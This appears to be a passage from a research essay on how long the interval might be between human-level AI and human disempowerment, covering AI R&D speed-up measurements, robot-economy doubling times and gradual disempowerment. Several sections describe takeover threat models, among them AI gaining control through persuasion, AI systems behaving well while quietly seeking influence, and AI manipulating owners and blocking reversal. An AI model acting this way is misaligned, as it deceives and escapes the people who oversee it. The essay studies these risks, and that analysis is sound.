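METR's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out research taste. AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and humans must do the rest. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and labour goes twice as far. At 90% it goes ten times as far, and at 99% a hundred times. But with values from the middle of METR's ranges, a hundredfold gain in labour raises research output less than threefold, because the model gives labour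 much less weight than chips. METR's median date for 99% automation was nevertheless 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and more of that growth came from chips than from labour.

Very powerful AI could therefore arrive within a decade even if the loop never takes off. The model does not cover the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence, so it gives no interval. Its results do suggest that the interval need not be long even if the loop fades, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

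### One parameter and twenty-one years

METR built the simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model's predicted date for the automated coder depended so heavily on one setting. That setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, and changing it alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal had attacked the same assumption in 2025, in a critique of the arrival forecast behind AI 2027. That forecast gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it started at a minute or at a day. Other curves fit the past data equally well and never become infinite, so the data could not justify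 the forecast's arrival date. The critique also found faults in the code and in the authors' description of it.

Lifland accepted some of these faults and changed the model, but told AXRP that the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Lifland also said that the 10% had been a crude guess, and that forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. That is a reasonable defence of making a forecast, but in making it Lifland concedes titotal's main point, that the modelling adds little to its assumptions.

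Both titotal and METR criticised estimates of when the interval begins. A forecaster could get that date wrong by twenty years and still be right about how long the interval lasts. But estimates of its length have a similar weakness, because they depend on r, or on M and beta, and forecasters have less data on those than on time horizons.

### What AI had done to the pace of research by late 2026

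Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.04 to 1.2 times | Coding, in a METR study of developers |
| 1.7 times | All labour in AI research, in a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| 4 times | Average answer in an internal Anthropic survey, April 2026 |
| About 12 times | Informal reports by Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 |
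| 1.9 times | Improvement of Anthropic's models, from all causes |

The low speed-up figures from METR's study are probably underestimates. Developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, and METR has since found that hardly anybody will give up AI for long enough to make the comparison. Surveys probably overestimate the speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging their own speed-up.

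An increase in code output doesn't show how much AI has sped up research. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's February note, has examined what can be inferred from Anthropic's code output. If researchers once spent half their time coding and the rest of the job cannot go any faster, even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code. A larger increase means either that AI has sped up the other half too or that people now write code they once wouldn't have bothered with.

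The best measurement is based on results. METR produced it by sending some of its staff into Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over those eleven weeks, their combined effort came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

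Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR concluded that the speed-up was about 2 times on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

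Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the 80% share it attributed to AI is a judgement, and it matters a great deal for the loop.

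### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

The figure of 1.9 covers progress from added chips as well as from software, so it is not a progress multiplier. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software and chips normally each contribute half of all progress, and the contribution from chips has not sped up, software must improve 2.4 times as fast as before. If the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models is more accurate, the same calculation gives a software speedup of about 1.6 times.

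Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI has made software progress two to three times faster. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so their labour must have sped up by more than that. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is roughly the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the current figure higher, at perhaps ten, because researchers have been using up easy ideas faster than usual for several months. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more useful than giving each of them nine colleagues.

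The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. METR's February model gives labour much less weight, partly because it counts additional workers instead of faster ones. At the model's central values, the same software speed-up would require many times more labour. Inferring labour from the software speed-up is therefore much less certain than measuring the speed-up itself.

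Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also cautions in the same essay that, because ideas get harder to find, help from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. A single measurement shows that research has sped up but not whether it will speed up further, so it cannot show whether r is above 1.

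In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the simulations in which AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. To capture the trend, they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, and the forecast became slower. Even so, an increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the extra speed due to AI more than tripled, doubling about every three and a half months. Two estimates are very little to base a trend on, and the November one could easily be 1.3.

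### Errors about the date and errors about the interval

The group's arrival dates have moved a long way in both directions. On the most direct comparison, the December 2025 model put full coding automation about five years later than the older model did. Two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The older model had assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research keeps it doubled forever, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in chips and staff, a limited supply of experiments, and new estimates of other parameters each added about a year.

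The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

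In August the group gave most weight to a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and he expected full automation at a speed-up of about 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. The methods based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue produced similar dates.

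These revisions mostly concern when the interval starts, as does *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. They calculated that if everything continued at 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That would lengthen the interval itself by half, but it assumes that the slower pace continues after AI automates coding. Benchmark progress before that point is weak evidence of how strongly AI will speed up research afterwards.

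METR's finding is different because it concerns the feedback loop itself. Less than three months before Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote their update, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of AI 2027, although most other measures are behind it. The result is most directly evidence against the December decision to assume such a small speed-up from partly automated research. The older model's mathematics was still wrong, and the correction for ideas getting harder to find was right. Some other part of the new model must be too pessimistic, and the group has not yet worked out which.

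The six people who wrote the update all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They put the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If the automated coder had not already arrived when they wrote, these figures imply at least the same probability of a gap of less than fourteen months between automated coding and top-expert AI. Lifland's earlier median for that gap was fifteen months, so the forecast gap has changed much less than the forecast date.

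Lifland expects the interval to be shorter if AI can automate research sooner, and the December model's simulations show the same pattern, but Kokotajlo was not sure. A later start could also shorten the interval, because companies will have far more chips by then, and the first AI able to automate research could use all of them at once.

Since August the group's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no delay imposed by people. The forecasters have also adjusted by hand for things the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months between automated coding and top-expert AI, in case research includes slow steps that no model has captured. Halstead also capped each takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Five of the ten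 years in Lifland's slower cases could therefore depend on how quickly AI can build things.

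## How long it takes to build robots and factories

The time that construction adds to the interval depends on what must exist before humans lose control. Some scenarios need almost no new machinery, while others need enough robots and factories to keep the AI systems running without people, or an economy larger than the human one. If a robot economy doubles about once a year, as several forecasters estimate, the choice among these requirements can move the date of disempowerment by a decade.

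### How much AI systems must build first

An AI that takes control through persuasion and delegated authority, as in AI 2027, needs no robots of its own.

Killing everyone, by contrast, requires self-sufficiency. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for this in Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought they might pass within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated her in the magazine Asterisk, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years.

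AI might be able to take over while it still needs some human workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do work that keeps AI systems running. If that number fell to a few thousand, she points out, a takeover might need only a small group of willing or coerced workers. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the last manual tasks are scattered around the world. If the economy needs ore from a mine in Chile and robots can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be on site to do the other 1%.

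In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades an industry's automation by what would happen to its output if all the humans left. At adequacy, the machines would still produce something, however little. At parity, losing the humans would reduce output less than losing the AIs. At supremacy, output would rise, because the humans had only been slowing production down. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production, which includes chip plants, their suppliers and power stations. Cotra writes that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

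Supremacy is therefore a very late date for the loss of control. Cotra expects AI research to pass through all three levels in about five years. After that, she thinks AI production mainly depends on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

### From car plants to a billion robots

Carl Shulman, whose earlier work led to Davidson's takeoff model, described how that could happen on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He counted the time from the point when AI has improved its own software almost as far as the available chips allow. By then, intelligence is abundant, but there is too little physical labour. The robot industry makes only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry makes over 60 million cars. Shulman estimated that if car plants made the same mass of robots instead, they could produce about a billion human-sized ones a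 year. That works out to 90 kilograms per robot if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes.

People would do most of the manual work at first. Shulman guessed that physical hand motions make up about 10% of the work people do now, so moving office workers into factories could expand manual labour about tenfold. An AI that understood every step of the process would coach each worker through a headset. Without superhuman managers, American industry took several years to convert to military production in the Second World War.

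Shulman then asked how long a set of robots, computers and factories would take to produce another set like itself. A $50,000 robot working around the clock could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, so it would earn back its price in a few months. Physically reproducing the set takes longer. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years, but an economy that doubles every year has to build a whole new factory for this year's output, which makes the capital cost of each robot about ten times higher. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the end of wages to cut costs by about as much. That left a doubling time of less than a year, falling to months once the robots could do more physical work than all humans combined.

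Both factors of ten are rough guesses, and the result depends on their ratio. If the savings were threefold instead of tenfold, a doubling time of nine months would become about two and a half years.

Shulman's estimate does not include a date for a loss of control. He said the same expansion could happen whether AI systems had taken over or humans still ran civilisation.

### Where a doubling time of one year comes from

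Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Shulman's interview and add their own check in an appendix to AI 2027. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes 750,000 vehicles a year, weighing about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. They estimate the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has a bit more than half the floor area. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in roughly five months.

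This comparison leaves out the suppliers. The steel, batteries and electronics in a Tesla come from other plants, and an economy that copies itself has to reproduce those plants too, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming a doubling time of about a year. They also assume that superintelligent managers would convert industry about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. Over a few years, growth in their scenario speeds up by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten today's twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

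Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give the same figure in *The industrial explosion* (2025), which divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories that use today's physical technology copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, which would replace ordinary industry. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

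Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten with experience. They rely on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each robot it builds. Since a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, every later cost reduction would come that many doublings earlier. After this one-time gain, costs would fall by the same percentage with each doubling as before.

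These estimates are not independent, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with Forethought's analysis. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers better evidence because its calculation includes the suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one holds. He calculated the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

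An example with invented numbers shows why automation makes such a difference. An economy has machines and buildings worth 100. Each year they produce goods worth 80, after the cost of materials and power, and lose 10 in value through wear. If people consume four-fifths of the goods, 16 remains for investment. The stock then grows by 6 in the first year, and at that rate it doubles in about twelve years. If all 80 goes into new machines and buildings, the stock grows by 70 and doubles in about sixteen months. Countries don't invest like this now because they would have nobody to work in the extra factories.

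Binder found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result, because they make up a small part of the total. He used the production methods of 2017 and assumed no new technology, so actual growth could be faster.

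However, this growth rate applies to an economy that already has the robots and the right mix of industries. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few autonomous robots and not enough of the tools for building them. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity supply would double in about four years and double again two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

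### What ten doublings take

Ten doublings multiply a stock of robots by 1,024. The table starts with 50,000 humanoid robots, roughly the number that manufacturers produced between the start of 2025 and September 2026. A hundredfold increase gives 5 million, which might be enough for a self-sufficient AI population, since Cotra thinks one of reasonable size would need millions of robots. The number of robots in the last column is close to the world's working-age population.

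| Doubling time | 5 million robots | 50 million robots (a thousandfold increase) | 5 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| One year | 7 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| Three years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| One year at first, then 10% shorter each time | 5 years | 6.5 years | 8 years |

The bottom row shows the effect of learning. The 10% rate is invented, but even this modest improvement shortens the time for a thousandfold increase by more than a third.

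People could build some of the robots themselves. If they converted enough car plants to make 10 million robots in the first year, they would skip more than seven of the doublings. At one doubling a year, this would save more than seven years, which is longer than any plausible error in the date at which robots start building other robots. Converting human industry early is therefore as important as the doubling time, which gets most of the attention.

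Shulman estimated that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy that the Earth's heat balance would allow, so the economy as a whole could double roughly ten times before reaching the physical limit on this growth.

### Three views of technology after automated science

Robots and factories matter less if AI can invent something much better. In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would then make in each calendar year.

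On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology changes little. This AI then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries.

On the slower view, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate only if robots also automate making chips and generating power. The world would become unrecognisable within years, and people would see part of this change before AI could fully replace scientists.

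Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk from AI hold a third view, that there will be no takeoff. They think automated science might go modestly faster than human science, or might only make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

As an invented example, suppose the fast view means 200 years of progress in six months and the slower view means 100 years of progress in five years. That is 400 years of progress per calendar year under the fast view and 20 under the slower one, compared with one or two if there is no takeoff. An AI with the technology of the 2200s could probably defeat everyone else without building much first. At 20 years of progress a year, it would have to either build a lot of ordinary machinery or gain control in a way that doesn't require any.

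Someone can therefore expect human-level AI very soon and still expect a long interval. Cotra thinks many arguments about how worried to be are really about the length of this interval. In her comparison, she fixes the date of automated science at 2028 to separate views about the interval from views about when it starts, but she adds that people who expect a slower takeoff usually also expect automated science to arrive later.

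No one can yet measure the interval between human-level AI and human disempowerment. Robot production is evidence about the slower view, in which the feedback loop depends on factories, but it is hardly relevant to the fast view.

### Robots, chip plants and power in 2026

Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years.

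Counts of humanoid robots shipped in 2026 vary widely. For the first half of the year, the lowest count in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) is 19,100 worldwide. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claimed more than 40,000 from China alone. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted just over 22,000 in the first half and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total of over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If growth was steady, Counterpoint's figures imply that shipments doubled about every eight months.

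Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and about 19% worked as guides and shop assistants (Yang 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 machines, some of which work on real production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids could not do much useful work, so sales to researchers and marketing departments may be a poor guide to how fast production of useful robots would grow.

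They also estimated how fast production could rise if useful robots suddenly appeared at the end of 2027 and funding were unlimited. They thought manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year and each humanoid needs six, so that output would supply only 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any.

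Shulman's billion robots a year would need 2,000 times that supply, or eleven doublings of the reducer industry. Robots of another design might need fewer reducers, but a comparison by weight leaves out constraints like this one. AI 2027's million robots a month is more modest, but it is still more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible after three years, and the scenario gets there in about one. The two don't contradict each other, because Denain and Rivière's estimate assumes human managers and excludes robots that build robots, while AI 2027 relies heavily on superintelligent managers to expand production faster.

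Factories can be built quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière estimated that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months. They calculated that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

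Chip plants take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, about three and a half years later. Many plants can be built at once, but long construction times make rapid doubling very expensive. If chip production is to double every year and each plant takes three and a half years to build, the industry must always have about ten times its existing capacity under construction. If each plant took nine months, the industry would need only about 70% of its existing capacity under construction.

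Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of power supply comes from his model of the transition, in which a planner weighs consumption now against faster growth later. It suggests that electricity could slow a robot economy in its first few years even if robots and factories were ready.

### The case for a slow pace

Lee expects delay mainly because robots have spread more slowly than he expected before. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, yet they are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, human support staff and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and win approval from regulators. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary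 abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

Reliability affects the doubling time. Suppose each robot, with its share of the factories, can make one new robot a year. If robots never broke, the stock would double every year. If half of them wore out each year, the stock would grow by only 50% a year and take about twenty months to double. If they lasted a year on average, the stock would not grow at all. Lee also argues that human hands are far better than robotic ones at handling objects and that human bodies, unlike any factory-made machine, can repair themselves.

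Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip plant is not written down. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. An AI would have to recover the unwritten knowledge by trial and error, and each trial of a new process takes time, however fast the AI thinks. Shulman accepts a version of this point. He expects AI to improve software first because better software works at once on every existing chip, while a new chip design takes months to produce.

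Raw materials look like a weaker constraint. Binder estimates that mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would not slow growth much. Oil is the only material he expects to run short, once the economy has grown several times over.

Permits could matter more. A factory that takes less than nine months to build in China takes over two years in the West, which shows that rules, labour and local suppliers can more than double construction time. Binder replies that a country that forbids the robots will fall behind one that allows them. This is a good reason to doubt that rules would stop construction everywhere, but even a two-year delay in the countries that lead in AI would be much longer than the nine months to loss of control in AI 2027.

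Together these points make a strong case against a robot economy that doubles within months of human-level AI. An industry can grow only as fast as the scarcest part it cannot replace, and chip plants, reducers and power stations all have to expand at once. The case for Lee's fifty years is much weaker. Even if production never rose above the 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, manufacturers would make 100 million in ten years. If production doubled every year from that level, they would make 100 million in less than four years.

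The best reply to Lee is that AI can use human workers until robots are good enough. People already have hands, and billions have smartphones through which an AI could instruct them. Binder adds that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because automation would free people from the other nineteen. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers, since chips are scarce and automating those jobs would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trying them.

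This removes the need to perfect the robots before anything else can begin, though it doesn't make concrete set faster or shorten the wait for chipmaking equipment. Lee accepts much of this argument. He thinks AI could make all the high-level decisions in a society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry out its instructions, a decade or more before robots can do everything humans can. He hopes people would refuse to live that way. If they could refuse, by walking out of the power stations and chip plants together, they would not yet have passed the point of no return. But they would have to realise they needed to, and agree to do it, while the AI was giving them their instructions.

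## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a takeover

Workers at power stations and chip plants can use strikes as leverage only while the economy needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that this need is also much of the reason governments, companies and cultures serve people. If AI removed it, the paper argues, humans could permanently lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize power. The paper doesn't estimate how long this would take. Estimates by others, and remarks by one of its authors, imply anything from under a decade to several decades after human-level AI.

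People influence institutions directly when they vote, buy things or invest, and indirectly because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and fight. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because free, educated people made them richer and stronger than their rivals.

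The first loss is economic. Duvenaud expects that employing humans will be more trouble than it is worth. He accepts in principle the common objection from economists that people will always find some paid work, since even a less productive worker can do something worth paying for. But he compares hiring humans to hiring 12-year-olds, which companies wouldn't want to do at a dollar an hour. He thinks that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will eventually seem irresponsible.

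The state changes next, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. Citizens who depend on its payments also have a strong incentive to spend their free time campaigning for more. Duvenaud expects governments that tolerate this campaigning to become unstable and those that restrict protest to do better. Once machines can also do the fighting, rulers need the public's cooperation less.

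Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. In the past, groups whose customs seriously harmed them tended to die out or adopt others. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. If AI systems produce much of the world's culture and pass it on to each other, ideas that are bad for people could spread without holding back the economy.

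Each loss makes the others worse. People with less economic weight have less political influence, and states that use AI to shape opinion make it harder for people to organise against them. In *Position* (2025), the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. People could lose control this way even if every AI did what its user asked, whereas in AI 2027 officials come to rely on an AI that is secretly working against them.

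### Christiano's 2019 version

Paul Christiano had described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019), except that he assumed alignment had failed. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than what they actually want, such as reducing crime itself. At first people notice the difference and improve the measures. Later the system becomes too complex for them to correct, so they have to rely on AI, which again pursues something measurable. Investors still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have an effect on the world.

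Christiano thought people would really get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second half of the essay, the slow decline ends suddenly. Some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that is the best way to get it. They have less reason to do so once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

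He gave no interval either, though he said the problems scared him even if people had several years. He also noted that the story depends on AI being widely used. Wide use becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and without it the same failures would happen inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### From under a decade to several decades

The clearest dates come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on healthcare. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. He saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGIs and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance to a slower route, in which people gradually give up control and then die out from pollution, exhausted resources or war. On that route, he expected people to lose control mostly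 between 2030 and 2040 and the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050.

On Critch's timeline, if AGI arrived at the end of 2029, humans would lose control within about ten years and die out after ten to twenty. He expected the slow route to involve automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people, so his extinction dates require such an economy by the 2040s. That fits Ajeya Cotra's estimate in her debate with Lee, but on Lee's much slower estimate, people would still be indispensable in 2050.

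Duvenaud is less definite. He told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that there might be "a long period where things are kind of OK". People would live in luxury while a machine economy grew around them, and the danger would come when land, power or some other basic resource ran short. How soon that happened would depend on how quickly the machine economy doubled and on the physical limits described earlier.

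People could lose control well before the shortage, because Duvenaud expects competition for political power to move faster than competition for land. They might not notice the loss, because even 1% of the income of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would make them ten times richer than they are now.

Duvenaud also gives a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. This figure includes sudden takeovers, so it isn't an estimate for the gradual route alone. It also covers any date up to 2100, so it doesn't predict when the destruction would happen.

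The speed of AI research matters less in this scenario than in the others, because the AI is already good enough to replace people. The interval depends mostly on how quickly institutions adopt it, so the delay imposed by people becomes the largest term in the sum used earlier for the interval's length. Competition shortens the interval, since a company or army that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. People can lengthen it by coordinating, and if they can agree on what not to hand over, they may never lose control.

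Research speed still matters, because if superintelligence arrives within months of human-level AI, a misaligned system could take control before the gradual process has gone far. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which people lose some of their influence gradually and then the rest in a coup or an alignment failure. By that time much of the military might be automated, and few people would understand what the state was doing. The gradual process would then make a quick takeover easier, and the full interval would be some years of delegation followed by a short crisis.

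The start of the interval is also unclear. Duvenaud says gradual disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways. If people give up a lot of influence before AI reaches human level, they will have less left to lose afterwards, and the interval from human-level AI to disempowerment will be shorter.

### A loss without a date

Duvenaud compares the future of human owners to what happened to kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. The British monarchy shows how hard such a change is to date. Queen Anne issued the last royal veto in 1708, but nobody knew then that it would be the last. Her successors kept the formal right to veto bills, but at some point using it stopped being realistic.

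*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), like the definition used so far, defines disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions without being disempowered, because they can still change the goals and the rules.

Both parts are hard to date. The paper scores influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but the score depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Even if everyone agreed on a score, and it fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over forty years, they could still disagree about when control was lost. Someone who set the limit at 0.5 would date the loss to year 20, and someone who set it at 0.2 would date it to year 35.

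The second part depends on what would happen if people tried to take control back. Christiano told AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no alternative to those workers, who could stop any attempt to reverse the change. But a society that never tries will not find out when reversal became impossible. He had written in 2019 that military leaders might one day give an order and find that nobody carries it out, but that discovery would not tell them when they had lost control.

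The interval is also hard to measure because it is unclear whose control counts. If a few dozen politicians and company heads still direct the AI systems but nearly everyone else has lost their say, the interval has not ended by a strict definition of human disempowerment, because some humans are still deciding the collective future. For most people, though, this situation might differ only slightly from full disempowerment.

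Deger Turan, a co-author of Duvenaud's who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud admits that the claims it would have to measure are still very vague. Even a good index would only track human influence as it declined, and people would still have to judge whether they could reverse the decline.

### Owners, voters and truthful advisers

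The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, whose takeoff models appeared earlier. Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can make more copies until wages fall to roughly the cost of running one, or governments can tax the wages at more than 50%. Humans would also be the customers for the culture AI produces, so culture that harmed them would sell badly.

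Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He worries that if a small group of humans nominally owns a vast economy they neither run nor understand, nobody may respect their property rights. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against humans collecting a modest income from such an economy forever.

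Davidson's economic argument depends on people keeping control of the state, because governments and courts enforce ownership. Davidson expects some people to keep that control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people in charge of them could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants whether they were about to lose power. These leaders would also find it easier to cooperate because they would deal with each other repeatedly, and anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

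Duvenaud answers that good advice may not be enough. Many people could see the First World War coming, he says, and their efforts to prevent it contributed to the problem. He also doubts that governments would let the public have fully loyal AI, since it would help users organise against them. Officials might have AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else has a restricted version.

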